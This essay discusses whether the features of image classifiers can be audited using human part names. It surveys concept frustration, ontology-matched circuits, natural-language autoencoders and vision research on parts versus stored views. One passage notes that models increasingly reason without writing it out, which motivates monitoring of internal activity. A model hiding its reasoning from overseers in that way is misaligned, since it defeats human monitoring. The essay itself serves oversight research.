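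Some of Boge's evidence comes from a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures. Switching off units associated with trees removed trees from its pictures, as one would expect if those units functioned as a tree concept. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, for instance in bedrooms. Boge reasons that someone who understood what a bed is would never learn to connect it with a smudge, so the network had probably learned only which patterns of pixels go together. This inference seems hasty, because the smudge could be a flaw in how the network produces the picture rather than part of how it represents beds.

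Boge's other argument, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, is that a network might succeed by using features that are reliable and general but for which no person has a concept. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reacting to its questioner's body language. Machine learning researchers use the horse's name for networks that get the right answers by exploiting a clue that won't be there in other cases, such as the reeds behind a marsh bird. Boge has scientific uses in mind, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures. If a bird classifier relied on a subtle but reliable pattern in the plumage, an auditor who had only part names would have to give that pattern the nearest name or dismiss it as noise.

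### Will the gap close by itself?

One objection to Hewitt and colleagues is that human and machine concepts are converging. Language models once struggled to produce a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so more training on more data seems to enlarge the overlap. If that continues, auditors can keep their current vocabulary and wait for the overlap to grow.

AlphaZero provides some evidence that human concepts are not merely habits of human thought. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activity, even though it had never seen a human game and its training did not reward playing like a person.

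Hewitt and colleagues reply that the overlap may have grown while machines were catching up with people, but will shrink once machines surpass them. They also expect adversarial examples to persist. Their first point has some support from *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), which studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. As with any probe, a low score might mean only that the method can't read the form the information is in. The network may also stop encoding a concept after using it.

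The results from the two chess programs are compatible with the possibility that strong players, human or not, find many of the same ideas, and that the strongest find some more. If so, convergence would enlarge H ∩ M without emptying M − H. An auditor would find many familiar concepts but still need a way to handle the rest.

### Long descriptions and empty names

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words would be useful for any unfamiliar concepts that networks have. They concede that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, as people often do to extend their knowledge, but they say long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

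This concession weakens "we can't understand" to something closer to "we can't talk efficiently". For many audits, that inefficiency matters little, since an auditor can write "barred underside, on an upright bird, usually among reeds" once in a report. The chess study is a better reply than the one about houses, because Schut and colleagues had plenty of room to describe their concepts in English and still warned that their explanations might not capture them fully.

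Another alternative is to drop concepts and describe the network's computation exactly. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand how it works.

A harder objection is that naming a feature doesn't explain it. A mysterious feature is still mysterious after an auditor calls it "blicket". Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and that new words don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. They count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful, such as getting the model to behave as they want. "Lack" shows how low that standard is, since it reliably shortens answers but nobody knows why. This may be good enough for controlling a model, but an auditor has to judge whether the model's reliance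 on something is acceptable, and can't do that with a word whose meaning is unknown. A coined name does protect against false confidence, because a word like "blicket" doesn't suggest that the feature has already been explained.

### From chess and sentiment to beaks

The warning about confirmation bias applies equally to part names. Fifty photographs that strongly activate a feature will usually have some part in common, and an auditor who expects parts will find one. There is no downside to writing "beak_M" until someone has tested the label.

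The claim that apparently shared concepts always differ is less worrying for parts than for sentiment or quality. People disagree about what makes an answer good, so it is hard to establish where a model's standard departs from theirs, but they can see whether a photograph contains a beak. An auditor can therefore test the claim one feature at a time, by collecting and counting the photographs where a supposed beak feature is active without a beak or inactive with one. Some features may match the human concept.

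The chess results apply less well to a bird classifier. AlphaZero learned without human examples, whereas a bird classifier learns from photographs that people took and species names that people assigned. This makes it more likely to pick up human categories, though the panda-gibbon example shows that training on human labels doesn't guarantee human features.

Boge's example of the dog raises a difficulty specific to parts. Calling something a beak implies that it belongs to a bird. A feature may respond to beak-shaped patches without having any such connection to anything else in the network. The label "beak" then implies more than is true, even if every photograph that activates the feature contains a beak. The car detector in InceptionV1 has at least some of this part-whole structure, because its weights make it respond more strongly to windows above wheels. So an auditor should treat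 "this feature responds to beaks" and "the network represents the beak as part of the bird" as separate claims, and look for evidence of the second in how later features use the beak feature.

The proposed remedy also needs some adjustment. An ordinary image classifier doesn't read words, so it has no table of word embeddings to add to. But the grandmasters learned from examples, and auditors could do the same. One group could study photographs that strongly activate a feature and others that don't, while a second group received only the label "striped belly". Both groups would then predict which new photographs activate the feature. If the group with the label did clearly worse, that would be direct evidence that the human name misrepresents what the feature responds to.

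## The case for using parts as testable and incomplete hypotheses

Suppose the group that received only the label "striped belly" predicts the feature correctly for 80 of 100 new photographs, and the group that studied examples gets 90 right. The label led to correct predictions most of the time, although a critic of part names would point to the gap between the groups. The first group's mistakes may also have something in common. If most of them involve plain-bellied birds standing upright, the auditor can next test whether the feature also responds to upright posture.

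On the middle position, a part label is a hypothesis about a feature. "Striped belly" predicts that the feature will be active for a striped-bellied bird on a lawn, inactive when someone paints out the stripes, and unaffected by a striped back. The auditor keeps the label while such predictions hold. When they fail, the auditor narrows the label, replaces it, or adds to the list of labels. The replacement might name another part or a background such as reeds, or it might be a newly coined word.

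Testing labels one at a time, though, could miss something the classifier relies on that nobody listed, even if every listed label passes. It would help to find some sign in the listed concepts that another is missing.

### When known concepts don't fit together

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose such a sign. In their example, Flatworld, someone who believes the Earth is flat keeps track of the distances to the North and South Poles. Moving towards one pole has always meant moving away from the other. Then a diver descends into the ocean and gets closer to both, which shows that the concept of depth is missing.

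In their simulation, the Earth has radius 1, and a traveller at depth d measures distances along a sphere of radius 1 − d. At an angle θ from the North Pole, the two distances are

C₁ = (1 − d)θ and C₂ = (1 − d)(π − θ)

At any fixed depth, the two distances add up to the same total, so one rises as the other falls. Going deeper shrinks both. Someone who saw only the effect of depth would expect them to rise and fall together, but on the surface they move in opposite directions.

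More generally, given two known concepts and a third, we can mark each of the three pairs + if the two concepts tend to rise together and − if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the product of the three signs is negative, the triple is frustrated. The term comes from physics, where three neighbouring magnetic spins can have pairwise preferences that they can't all satisfy at once.

Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are weak enough (no stronger than −0.5 when they are equal), so Parisini and colleagues seem to go too far in calling frustration a contradiction. Frustration is better understood as a surprise, and a reason to look for a concept that would explain it.

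### Why ordinary distance misses it

To look for frustration inside a network, the researchers need a direction for each concept. For the known concepts, they train a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that estimates each of them from the network's activity and then bases its answer only on those estimates. For possible missing concepts, they use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

The obvious way to compare two directions is by the ordinary angle between them. But many of the dictionary's directions have nothing to do with the task, and the angle takes no account of this. The researchers therefore train a third model, a small classifier that can use all of the activity, and measure the similarity of two directions u and v by

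the average of p(1 − p)(g · u)(g · v)

scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to one of two answers, and g is the direction in which a small change to the activity would shift that answer fastest. The average covers inputs on which the classifier is fairly undecided. Two directions therefore count as similar if moving along either one pushes the answer the same way.

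An auditor who inspects photographs one by one can't detect frustration with this measure. If q₁ and q₂ are the known directions and v is the third, the product of the three similarities contains each of g · q₁, g · q₂ and g · v twice, so it can't be negative for a single photograph. Frustration appears only in the average across photographs, when the same directions affect the answer differently in different photographs.

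Fifty simulations used a round Earth and fifty used a flat one, where depth has no effect on the two distances. The task was to tell whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance of a given point. The task-based measure showed significantly more frustration on the round Earth, but the same measure with ordinary angles did not distinguish the round Earth from the flat one.

They also worked out how a missing concept affects accuracy. In a simple case of their formula, let k be a known concept and u = rk + e a missing one, where k and e are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The correct answer is "yes" when k + u is positive. If r is greater than −1, the best classifier that knows only k is right with probability

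1/2 + arctan(1 + r)/π

This is 75% when the concepts are unrelated (r = 0), 81% when r = 0.5, and 65% when r = −0.5. So a missing concept does the most harm when it opposes the known ones. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate and distorted the relations among their learned concepts. The unrestricted classifier did equally well whether the missing concepts opposed the known ones or reinforced them, so frustration had not simply made the task harder.

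### Gulls, terns and reeds

One of the two real tasks was to tell gulls from terns in the CUB photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tend to occur together. The third concept was a solid wing pattern, which correlates positively with white upperparts but negatively with a gull-like shape. The three correlations therefore have signs +, + and −, which makes the triple frustrated. The other task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment tend not to occur together, but both correlate positively with intense sentiment.

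For each task, Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck model on two concepts and another on all three. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two when it was measured by the task-based method, but not when it was measured by ordinary angles. So adding a concept to the list can change how a model represents the concepts already there, as the middle position would predict.

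The evidence is thin, however. In both tasks the p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers also chose triples they knew to be frustrated and withheld a concept they already had, so they did not discover an overlooked one.

The method also can't detect every missing concept. Frustration can reveal one that conflicts with the auditor's list, but a shortcut that agrees with the list can pass unnoticed. Suppose the list includes striped bellies and upright posture but not reeds. Striped marsh birds often stand upright among reeds, so all three go together, all three signs are positive, and nothing is frustrated. The method then misses the reeds, even though an audit should catch that kind of clue.

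### Matching a network to concepts and their relations

Frustration uses only the signs of the relations between concepts. An ontology can contain more specific relations, which can also be tested. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, matched image networks to WordNet, a database of word meanings that records, for instance, that a cat is a feline and a feline is a carnivore.

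Their networks classified photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In a separate collection of photographs, people had outlined and labelled objects. Since every cat is an animal, an area labelled "cat" also counts as "animal". By adding these broader labels, the researchers expanded 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts without new annotation.

They then matched units to concepts using Network Dissection's overlap score and a new score that divides the overlap by the concept's area alone, so a unit can score well on one concept even if it also responds to others. The two scores can lead to different hypotheses about the same unit. For one unit in the network ResNet-18, the best match was "house" by the older score (0.098) and "bandstand" by the new one (0.631), and the pictures that activated the unit most strongly contained both.

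Relations between concepts help determine which directions form a circuit. Two directions are linked if one comes before the other in the network and their concepts are similar enough according to WordNet. One circuit in AlexNet, an older image classifier, contained 27 units matched to six concepts such as "shirt", "sweater" and "trouser". Switching off all 27 reduced accuracy on clothing stores by 8 percentage points and on dressing rooms by 5, but hardly affected most other scenes. Switching off only the units for "jersey" had a smaller and less specific effect. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it removed fewer units. Switching off 27 randomly chosen units would have been a better control.

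Massidda and Bacciu also trained directions to match particular concepts and found that earlier directions consistently excited later ones within circuits of related concepts. When they shuffled the concepts, the average influence was zero. This is evidence that the ontology's relations, and not only its separate labels, correspond to something in the network.

These relations were "is a kind of" and general similarity, not "is a part of", but the same approach could test whether a network represents the beak as part of the bird. If it does, a beak direction should excite a later bird direction more than directions for unrelated things do. The number of circuits would still depend on the researchers' choices, since a loose enough similarity threshold connects everything.

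### Does a network's activity break down into a list?

Adding and removing labels makes most sense if there is a complete list to work towards. Under the strong feature hypothesis, such a list exists because everything a network computes can be broken down into directions that each stand for something people could name. A lot of evidence supports the weaker hypothesis that networks represent many properties as directions, but this could be true even if the strong hypothesis is false.

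One reason for doubt is that some steps in a computation don't correspond to anything in the input. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter does from the photographs on which it equals 7 without first understanding the program. A network may contain similar intermediate quantities, and no name for a part, or for anything else in a picture, would fit them.

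Some knowledge may also not be stored in any one place. AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through many possible continuations. If it selects a move because of how hundreds of those continuations turned out, the reason for the choice may be spread across the whole search and not represented by any direction in the network's activations.

It's also unclear how finely to divide a list. A network that handles three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, but a large enough dictionary could assign a separate entry to each of the nine combinations. That dictionary would be longer and give a worse account of how the network works. Similarly, "striped belly" could be a single feature or a combination of two.

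In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is much more optimistic. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a unit's activity) have one main function, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, also withdraws that paper's best-known example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to be spread over dog detectors. Nothing later in the network uses that combination of units. In an improved version of InceptionV1, at least 99% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

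If this holds up, auditors can often start from single units, and the earlier evidence against doing so mattered less than it seemed. But it doesn't establish the strong feature hypothesis, because a network could have a nameable function for nearly every unit and still depend on interactions that no list of those functions describes.

The middle position can still hold if the strong hypothesis fails, but with a more modest aim. An auditor can still show that a classifier relies on reeds by finding one feature and switching it off. Showing that the classifier relies on nothing objectionable would require a complete account, which a growing list of parts may never provide.

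### Ordinary language without a fixed list

Anthropic's interpretability team has also lowered its ambitions. Its main aim used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch bad behaviour. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

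For Lindsey, the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and use monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. One way to make that activity readable is to translate it into text with a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model receives an activity vector h and writes a description z. A second copy reads only z and produces a reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the average of

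‖h − ĥ‖²

so a good description is one from which the second copy can rebuild the activity. Whereas a sparse autoencoder is limited to its dictionary, the description here can be any text at all.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the text contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. The descriptions were a hypothesis, which the researchers confirmed with evidence from outside the model's activity.

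Such checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so deleting claims isn't a reliable way to identify which ones are true.

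This is evidence for using ordinary language without a fixed list, but not for using parts in particular. It also can't be applied directly to a bird classifier, which can't describe its own activity in words. Someone would have to train a separate model to write the descriptions, and that model would have its own vocabulary.

### Can a revisable label be wrong?

People who favour a fixed list of parts can object that a revisable vocabulary may never be refuted. If the "striped belly" feature also responds to ploughed fields, the auditor can rename it "striped belly or ploughed field". After enough exceptions, the label fits every photograph seen so far without teaching the auditor anything. Cammarata's figure of 90% raises a similar worry because it allows a main function to have related secondary ones, and Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on what counts as one thing.

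The best answer is to derive a prediction from each label before checking how the unit responds. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of units partly by how well they predict when the units will fire. An auditor could repeat this test on new photographs after every revision of a label, and penalize longer labels. "Striped belly or ploughed field" would then have to predict enough new cases to justify its extra words.

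Critics of part names also object that the first list may steer every later revision. Frustration depends on pairs of concepts already on the list, so a different pair could point to a different gap. In the gull and tern task, even the missing concept came from CUB's own attributes. The starting point can steer free-text descriptions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their describing model on another model's summaries, which used short paragraphs with bold headings, and that style persisted through all the later training. They don't report whether the choice of topics also persisted, but a starting point that fixed the style probably affected the content too.

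Auditors could measure how much their initial list of parts matters by starting from different lists. One auditor could begin with PASCAL-Part's list for birds and another with CUB's, which divides them differently. Each would independently revise labels for the same features, then use them to predict the features' activity on the same new photographs. If their predictions agreed, the choice of list would have mattered little. If each did well on different photographs, relying on either list alone would be risky.

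## Do people recognise objects by their parts or by stored views?

People talk about objects in terms of parts, as Tversky and Hemenway's lists of attributes show, but this doesn't show that they use those parts to recognise the objects. Vision researchers argued about whether they do for much of the 1980s and 1990s. People on both sides of the argument over using part names in audits still tend to assume that parts describe how people see.

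In one theory, you recognise a bicycle by finding its parts and working out how they fit together. In the other, you compare what you see with stored views of bicycles from particular angles. Supporters of both theories tested them mostly by rotating objects. If people recognise objects by their parts, a new angle should make little difference as long as the same parts are visible. If they rely on stored views, they should do worse the further the new angle is from any they have seen.

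### From cones to geons

Peissig and Tarr (2007) write in *Visual Object Recognition* that the modern study of object recognition arguably began with a 1978 paper by Marr and Nishihara. Marr and Nishihara proposed that people recognise objects by structural descriptions, which represent an object as parts joined by explicit spatial relations. Each part is a generalised cone, the solid that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along an axis. For example, a circle of constant size sweeps out a cylinder, and a shrinking circle sweeps out an ordinary cone. The description records where the parts are relative to the object, not to the viewer, so it stays the same from every angle. Marr and Nishihara did no experiments to test the proposal.

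Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, kept the solid parts but limited their variety. The cross-section of a part can have straight or curved edges. It can look the same after both a reflection and a quarter turn, after a reflection only, or after neither. It can stay the same size along the axis, expand, or expand and then contract. The axis can be straight or curved. These options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 kinds of part, which Biederman called geons.

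Biederman chose these attributes because a viewer can read them from simple properties of the edges in an image. A straight edge in an image nearly always comes from a straight edge in the world, because a curved edge looks straight from very few angles. He relied on five such "non-accidental" properties: straightness, smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and edges that end at a common point. Metric properties, such as the length of a part or the exact angle between two parts, change continuously in the image as the object turns. People are also slow and unreliable at judging them. Deciding whether a line is 10, 12 or 14 centimetres long can take longer than recognising a whole object.

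The relations between geons matter as much as the geons. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same arc attached to the top makes a bucket. Biederman compares this to speech, where "fur" and "rough" contain the same sounds in a different order.

A set of 36 geons could be enough to distinguish the objects people know. Biederman estimated that people know at most about 3,000 everyday categories with ten distinguishable types in each, or 30,000 objects. A person would have to learn four or five a day to know that many by the age of 18. Three geons can be chosen from the 36 in 8,436 ways if repeats are allowed, so four arrangements of each choice would cover all 30,000.

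Biederman meant the theory to explain only how people first categorise an isolated object, usually at the level of "chair" or "bird". As Peissig and Tarr point out, it doesn't explain how people recognise a fairy-wren, which is the kind of task the bird classifier performs.

### The binding problem

Suppose a network has one unit for each geon and one for each relation. A cylinder on top of a brick activates the units for "cylinder", "brick", "above" and "below". A brick on top of a cylinder activates the same four. The network detects both shapes and both relations but doesn't represent which shape is above the other. This is the binding problem, which also arose for the bird with a striped back and a plain belly.

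One solution is to have a unit for every combination, such as "cylinder above". But the number of units then multiplies with every further property, and whatever the network learns about cylinders above things doesn't carry over to cylinders below them. Hummel and Biederman's 1992 model, JIM, uses timing instead. Units that describe the same geon fire together, and units that describe different geons fire at different moments. For a cylinder on a brick, the pattern looks roughly like this:

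| Moment | Units that fire |
|---|---|
| 1 | cylinder, vertical, above |
| 2 | brick, horizontal, below |

If the brick were on top, the unit for "above" would fire at the same time as the unit for "brick". *Dynamic Binding* describes an earlier version of the network, which takes a set of edges as input. Configurations of edges activate units for local properties, such as corners and axes of symmetry, and the network eventually produces a description of the object's geons and how they relate.

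JIM showed that a network can build a structural description, but *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) acknowledges two weaknesses. JIM worked only on simplified line drawings, and its synchronised firing may be too slow, since people can recognise objects in about a tenth of a second. Biederman replies to the first that people find the relevant edges easily, so the problem must have a solution. That is true, but it doesn't show that people then assemble the edges into geons.

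### Recognition from stored views

Storing views sounds hopeless at first, because every object has infinitely many of them. Poggio and Edelman (1990), in *A network that learns to recognize three-dimensional objects*, found a way to manage with a few. Logothetis, Vetter and colleagues (1994), in *View-based Models of 3D Object Recognition and Class-specific Invariances*, explain how the network works. It has one unit per stored view, and apart from a simple extra term its output is

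f(x) = c₁h₁(x) + c₂h₂(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x), where hᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − tᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x describes the new image, in the simplest version as a list of the positions of an object's corners. The stored view tᵢ is a list of the same kind, and hᵢ is 1 when the new image matches it exactly and falls towards 0 as the two diverge. The number σ determines how quickly hᵢ falls. The weights cᵢ come from training on the stored views and on views of similar objects. A large f means the network has recognised the object.

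A few views can be enough because the network interpolates well between them, although it extrapolates badly. As an example, we can measure the distance between two views by the angle between them, store views at 0° and 75°, and set both weights to 1 and σ to 30°. The output is then 1.04 at a stored view and 0.92 halfway between the two, but only 0.46 at a view 37.5° beyond either of them.

Poggio and Edelman's network learned to recognise a bent wire from four views. Each unit responded much more strongly to its own view of that wire than to 300 other wires, and the units' combined output was nearly the same whichever way the wire faced. So a system can recognise an object from new angles without explicitly representing its parts or their relations.

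This model is incomplete too. Biederman objects that it doesn't explain how the network matches the corners in a new image to those in a stored one. Joining the same corners in a different order would make a different wire.

### Tests with bent wires

*How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* (Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr, 1994) describes an experiment in which Bülthoff and Edelman tested, in 1992, whether people extrapolate as badly as the network does. People first watched a computer-generated wire rock 15° either way around each of two viewpoints 75° apart. They then saw single still views, some of the same wire and some of similar ones, and had to say whether each showed the original wire. They were not told whether they were right.

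The new views of the target lay between the two trained viewpoints, beyond them on the same circle, or on a circle at right angles to it. The error rates also depended on whether the trained viewpoints were side by side or one above the other:

| New view | Trained side by side | Trained one above the other |
|---|---|---|
| Between | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Beyond | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| At right angles | 26.9% | 21.7% |

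If people had formed a description of the wire that was independent of viewpoint, the error rates within each column would be similar. Instead, they are lowest between the trained views in both columns, as interpolation predicts. The right-angle views are harder to explain because they have the highest error rate in one column and the second lowest in the other. In the numerical example above, a view 37.5° away at right angles scores 0.49, about the same as one beyond the trained pair. Bülthoff and colleagues suggest that vertical changes of viewpoint matter more than horizontal ones. They added this assumption after seeing the results, but it alone accounts for the order in both columns.

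The limited depth information in flat pictures may explain some of people's errors. In a related experiment, adding binocular depth lowered the average error rate from 14.0% to 8.1%, but errors still depended on the angle.

Alternatively, people may start with separate views and merge them into a single description as they become familiar with an object. Tarr and Pinker tested this by teaching people the names of a few new shapes from one viewpoint and then letting them practise with several others. Practice made people about equally fast from all of these viewpoints, which either theory can explain. When the researchers then showed the shapes from new viewpoints, response times again rose with the distance from the nearest familiar view, so practice seems to have added views rather than produced a description that works from any angle.

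Tarr and Pinker thought that people mentally rotate an unfamiliar view until it matches a stored one. Later brain imaging by Gauthier and colleagues counted against this. Peissig and Tarr report that it showed mental rotation and object recognition involve different brain regions, even though response times in the two tasks look nearly identical. Poggio and Edelman's network uses stored views but does not need mental rotation, so this result does not count against it.

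### Charm bracelets

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that bent wires are strange objects. Every segment is the same thin cylinder and only the angles differ, so someone who normally recognises objects by their geons couldn't use geons to tell the wires apart.

In 1993, Biederman and Gerhardstein replaced the middle segment of each of ten wires with a different geon. People studied one of these objects and then picked it out from the others at rotations of up to 60°. Rotation slowed their responses at a rate of about 5,000° per second, so a 60° turn added only around 12 milliseconds. Biederman and Gerhardstein concluded that people can recognise an object from a new angle immediately if it has parts with distinctive non-accidental properties, those parts distinguish it from the alternatives, and the same parts are visible from both angles. Bent wires fail the second condition.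 Different parts of a house are visible from the front and the back, which violates the third condition, so even on this theory people have to learn the two views separately.

Tarr and Bülthoff replied that the task was too easy because people knew both the target and the alternatives, so they could look for the one feature that distinguished the target.

Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, therefore gave people no chance to learn the objects. Each trial showed an unfamiliar two-part object for 400 milliseconds, a masking pattern, and then a second object for 300 milliseconds in a different place on the screen. People had to say whether the objects were the same, ignoring any rotation. Objects that differed did so in one part, either in a metric property, such as its length, or in a non-accidental property, such as whether its axis was straight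 or curved. A non-accidental change turns one geon into another. They matched the two kinds of change so that people noticed them equally well when both objects were shown from the same angle.

Rotating the second object by 57° on average raised errors in detecting geon differences by only 3.3 percentage points, but raised errors in detecting metric differences by 46.2 points, to 59.5%. Guessing would have produced 50% errors. After a rotation, people usually took objects with a metric difference to be the same object.

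These figures come from ten people and the six objects whose changes were equally noticeable from both angles, though a second group produced a similar pattern. When rotated and unrotated trials were mixed unpredictably, people again detected geon differences almost as well with rotation as without it. But they did worse than chance on metric differences even without rotation, so that version can't show how much rotation impairs their detection.

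The experiment is strong evidence that people detect non-accidental differences across rotation much better than metric ones, but weaker evidence that they build descriptions out of geons. A system that stored views would do well on the same trials if it also recorded whether each edge was straight or curved. Biederman and Bar accept this, but argue that if such a system also represented an object's parts explicitly, it would hardly differ from theirs.

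The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Turning an object changes the apparent length of its parts, so any observer, however it represents objects, will have trouble telling a slightly longer part from a rotated one. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, point out that earlier researchers had no measure of how much a set of objects changes with viewpoint. Without that measure, a large drop in performance after rotation may be due more to the objects than to how people recognise them. Biederman and Bar matched their two kinds of change for difficulty when the viewpoint stayed the same, but that doesn't make them equally difficult to detect when the viewpoint changes.

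### What the small costs mean

In 2000, Hayward and Tarr criticised Biederman and Bar's paper, focusing less on its main result than on the small drops in performance that rotation still causes when objects have distinctive geons. Their own experiments had found such drops with objects they considered extremely easy to tell apart. They took these drops to be real signs of viewpoint-dependent recognition, and noted that naming tasks produced them too.

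Biederman and Bar (2000) replied in *Differing views on views* that people's worse performance on rotated objects could have other causes. Rotation can foreshorten a part until it is hard to see whether it is straight or curved. People may also remember the angle along with the shape and use it when it helps. If all the tables in an experiment appeared on the left and all the chairs on the right, people might use position to tell them apart, but that wouldn't show that position is part of how they represent a chair's shape. In matching tasks, repeating an unrotated object in the same place also leaves the screen unchanged, which makes "same" an unusually easy answer and exaggerates the effect of rotation. Biederman and Bar had moved the second object on every trial to avoid this.

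These explanations are plausible, but if every drop in performance is attributed to a failure to see the parts clearly, no drop could count against the theory. Biederman and Bar needed a case where the angle changes a lot and the visibility of the parts doesn't. They propose half-turns of symmetrical objects seen from the side, which reverse the image but leave the same parts in view. Performance often worsens up to 90° and then improves towards 180°, so it seems to depend on what is visible rather than on the angle itself. Hayward and Tarr replied that older view-based models also predict that mirror images are easy to match. Biederman and Bar deny that Poggio and Edelman's model predicts this.

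The two sides disagreed less by then. Hayward and Tarr had given up mental rotation as an explanation and agreed that how far an object is rotated doesn't directly determine how much harder it is to recognise. Biederman and Bar said this had always been their position.

### Mixed accounts

Part of the disagreement arose because the two sides studied different tasks. People usually classify an object as a chair or a car about equally accurately from most angles, but they depend more on viewpoint when telling similar objects apart. Biederman's theory was originally about classification, whereas Bülthoff and colleagues limited their firmest conclusions to distinguishing similar objects.

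Even this division has exceptions. People name familiar objects faster from some angles than from others, as a stored-view theory would predict. However, Biederman observes that people seldom use precise measurements to tell similar things apart. Bird guides point out distinctive details in small regions, and visitors asked to tell apart two chairs of the same model look for a scratch or a stain.

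The view-based models also changed. Logothetis and colleagues thought it more realistic for most units to respond to pieces of an image than to a complete view, so that a network might recognise a face from its eyebrows alone or a mug from its colour. They expected some units to respond from any viewing angle and suggested that such units might underlie the recognition of geon-like components. A structural theorist could accept much of this, and the main remaining disagreement would be whether the system explicitly represents the relations between the pieces.

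In 2002, David Foster and Stuart Gilson tested the roles of parts and stored views together by asking people to tell apart new objects that differed either in how many parts they had or in a metric property, such as the length of a part. People found differences in the number of parts easier to detect, but rotation affected both kinds of difference in almost the same way. Foster and Gilson could summarise the results by adding independent contributions from the object's structure and its views. This fits badly with the idea that people use parts whenever they can and use views only when they can't.

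Brain imaging also suggests a mixture. *Object representations in ventral and dorsal visual streams* reports that seeing a cut-up and rearranged picture of a horse still affected the brain's later response to the horse. Nobody has stored a view of a rearranged horse, so interpolation between views can't easily explain this. In earlier behavioural work, however, seeing an object without attending to it made it easier to recognise later only if the picture was intact. Perhaps people need attention to separate an object into parts, and otherwise match it as a whole.

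Other results don't fit either theory well. Bülthoff and colleagues found that people recognised some views of a wire faster than others even when they had seen all of them equally often, so familiarity can't be the only reason for the difference. *The roles of symmetry and elongation in developing reference frames* favours a third theory, in which an object's geometry leads people to store it in a standard orientation. In monkeys, cells in the part of the brain most closely associated with object recognition also respond more consistently across viewpoints for some object structures than for others. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* found some of this consistency even for silhouettes, and could partly explain it without parts, by stretching and skewing one view to match another.

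Surroundings also affect recognition. Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow (2023), in *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, found that objects are harder to recognise from unusual angles, such as a cup seen from below, but that a fitting scene reduces the difficulty. Reeds may similarly help a birdwatcher who gets a poor look at a marsh bird. A classifier that uses the background therefore doesn't necessarily see differently from people, although using it can still be a fault.

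Peissig and Tarr reviewed twenty years of this work and concluded that the field had a great deal of data and too few models that could explain it. In one experiment, people saw a natural scene for 20 milliseconds, and about 150 milliseconds after it appeared, their brain activity differed depending on whether the scene contained an animal. At the time of the review, no theory of recognition accounted for results like this.

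### Naming parts and recognising by them

Biederman links recognition to language. Most people who glance at an object from the matching experiment can describe it as something like a vertical cylinder on a tilted wedge, and can say how it differs from the next object. A structural description makes this easy because it already contains the parts and the relation "on". It is much less clear how anyone could produce such a description from a stored view.

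This is a good reason to think that people represent parts somewhere. But they could recognise an object in one way and describe it in another. Anyone can describe one of the bent wires as a series of straight segments joined at angles, yet that description doesn't help people recognise the wire when it turns. Conversely, people easily tell apart faces whose differences they struggle to describe.

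Biederman's theory allows that people may not use every part they can name to recognise an object. People can name the bristles of a hairbrush, but Biederman thinks they are unlikely to identify individual bristles before they recognise the brush. They probably see the bristles as a texture first and can look at them one by one afterwards. Biederman also allowed that a viewer might recognise an object directly from arrangements of edges, even if the object seems to the viewer to consist of solid parts. If so, people would experience and describe the object in terms of its parts without using those parts to recognise it.

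Geons also differ from the parts on an annotator's list. A wheel and a coin are both short cylinders, so they could be the same geon in different sizes, while the word "wheel" covers wheels with and without spokes. A bird's belly has no visible boundary, so it has no geon of its own. Even if Biederman was right and people recognise all everyday objects by their geons, an auditor who labelled features "wheel" and "belly" would not be using the units of human recognition.

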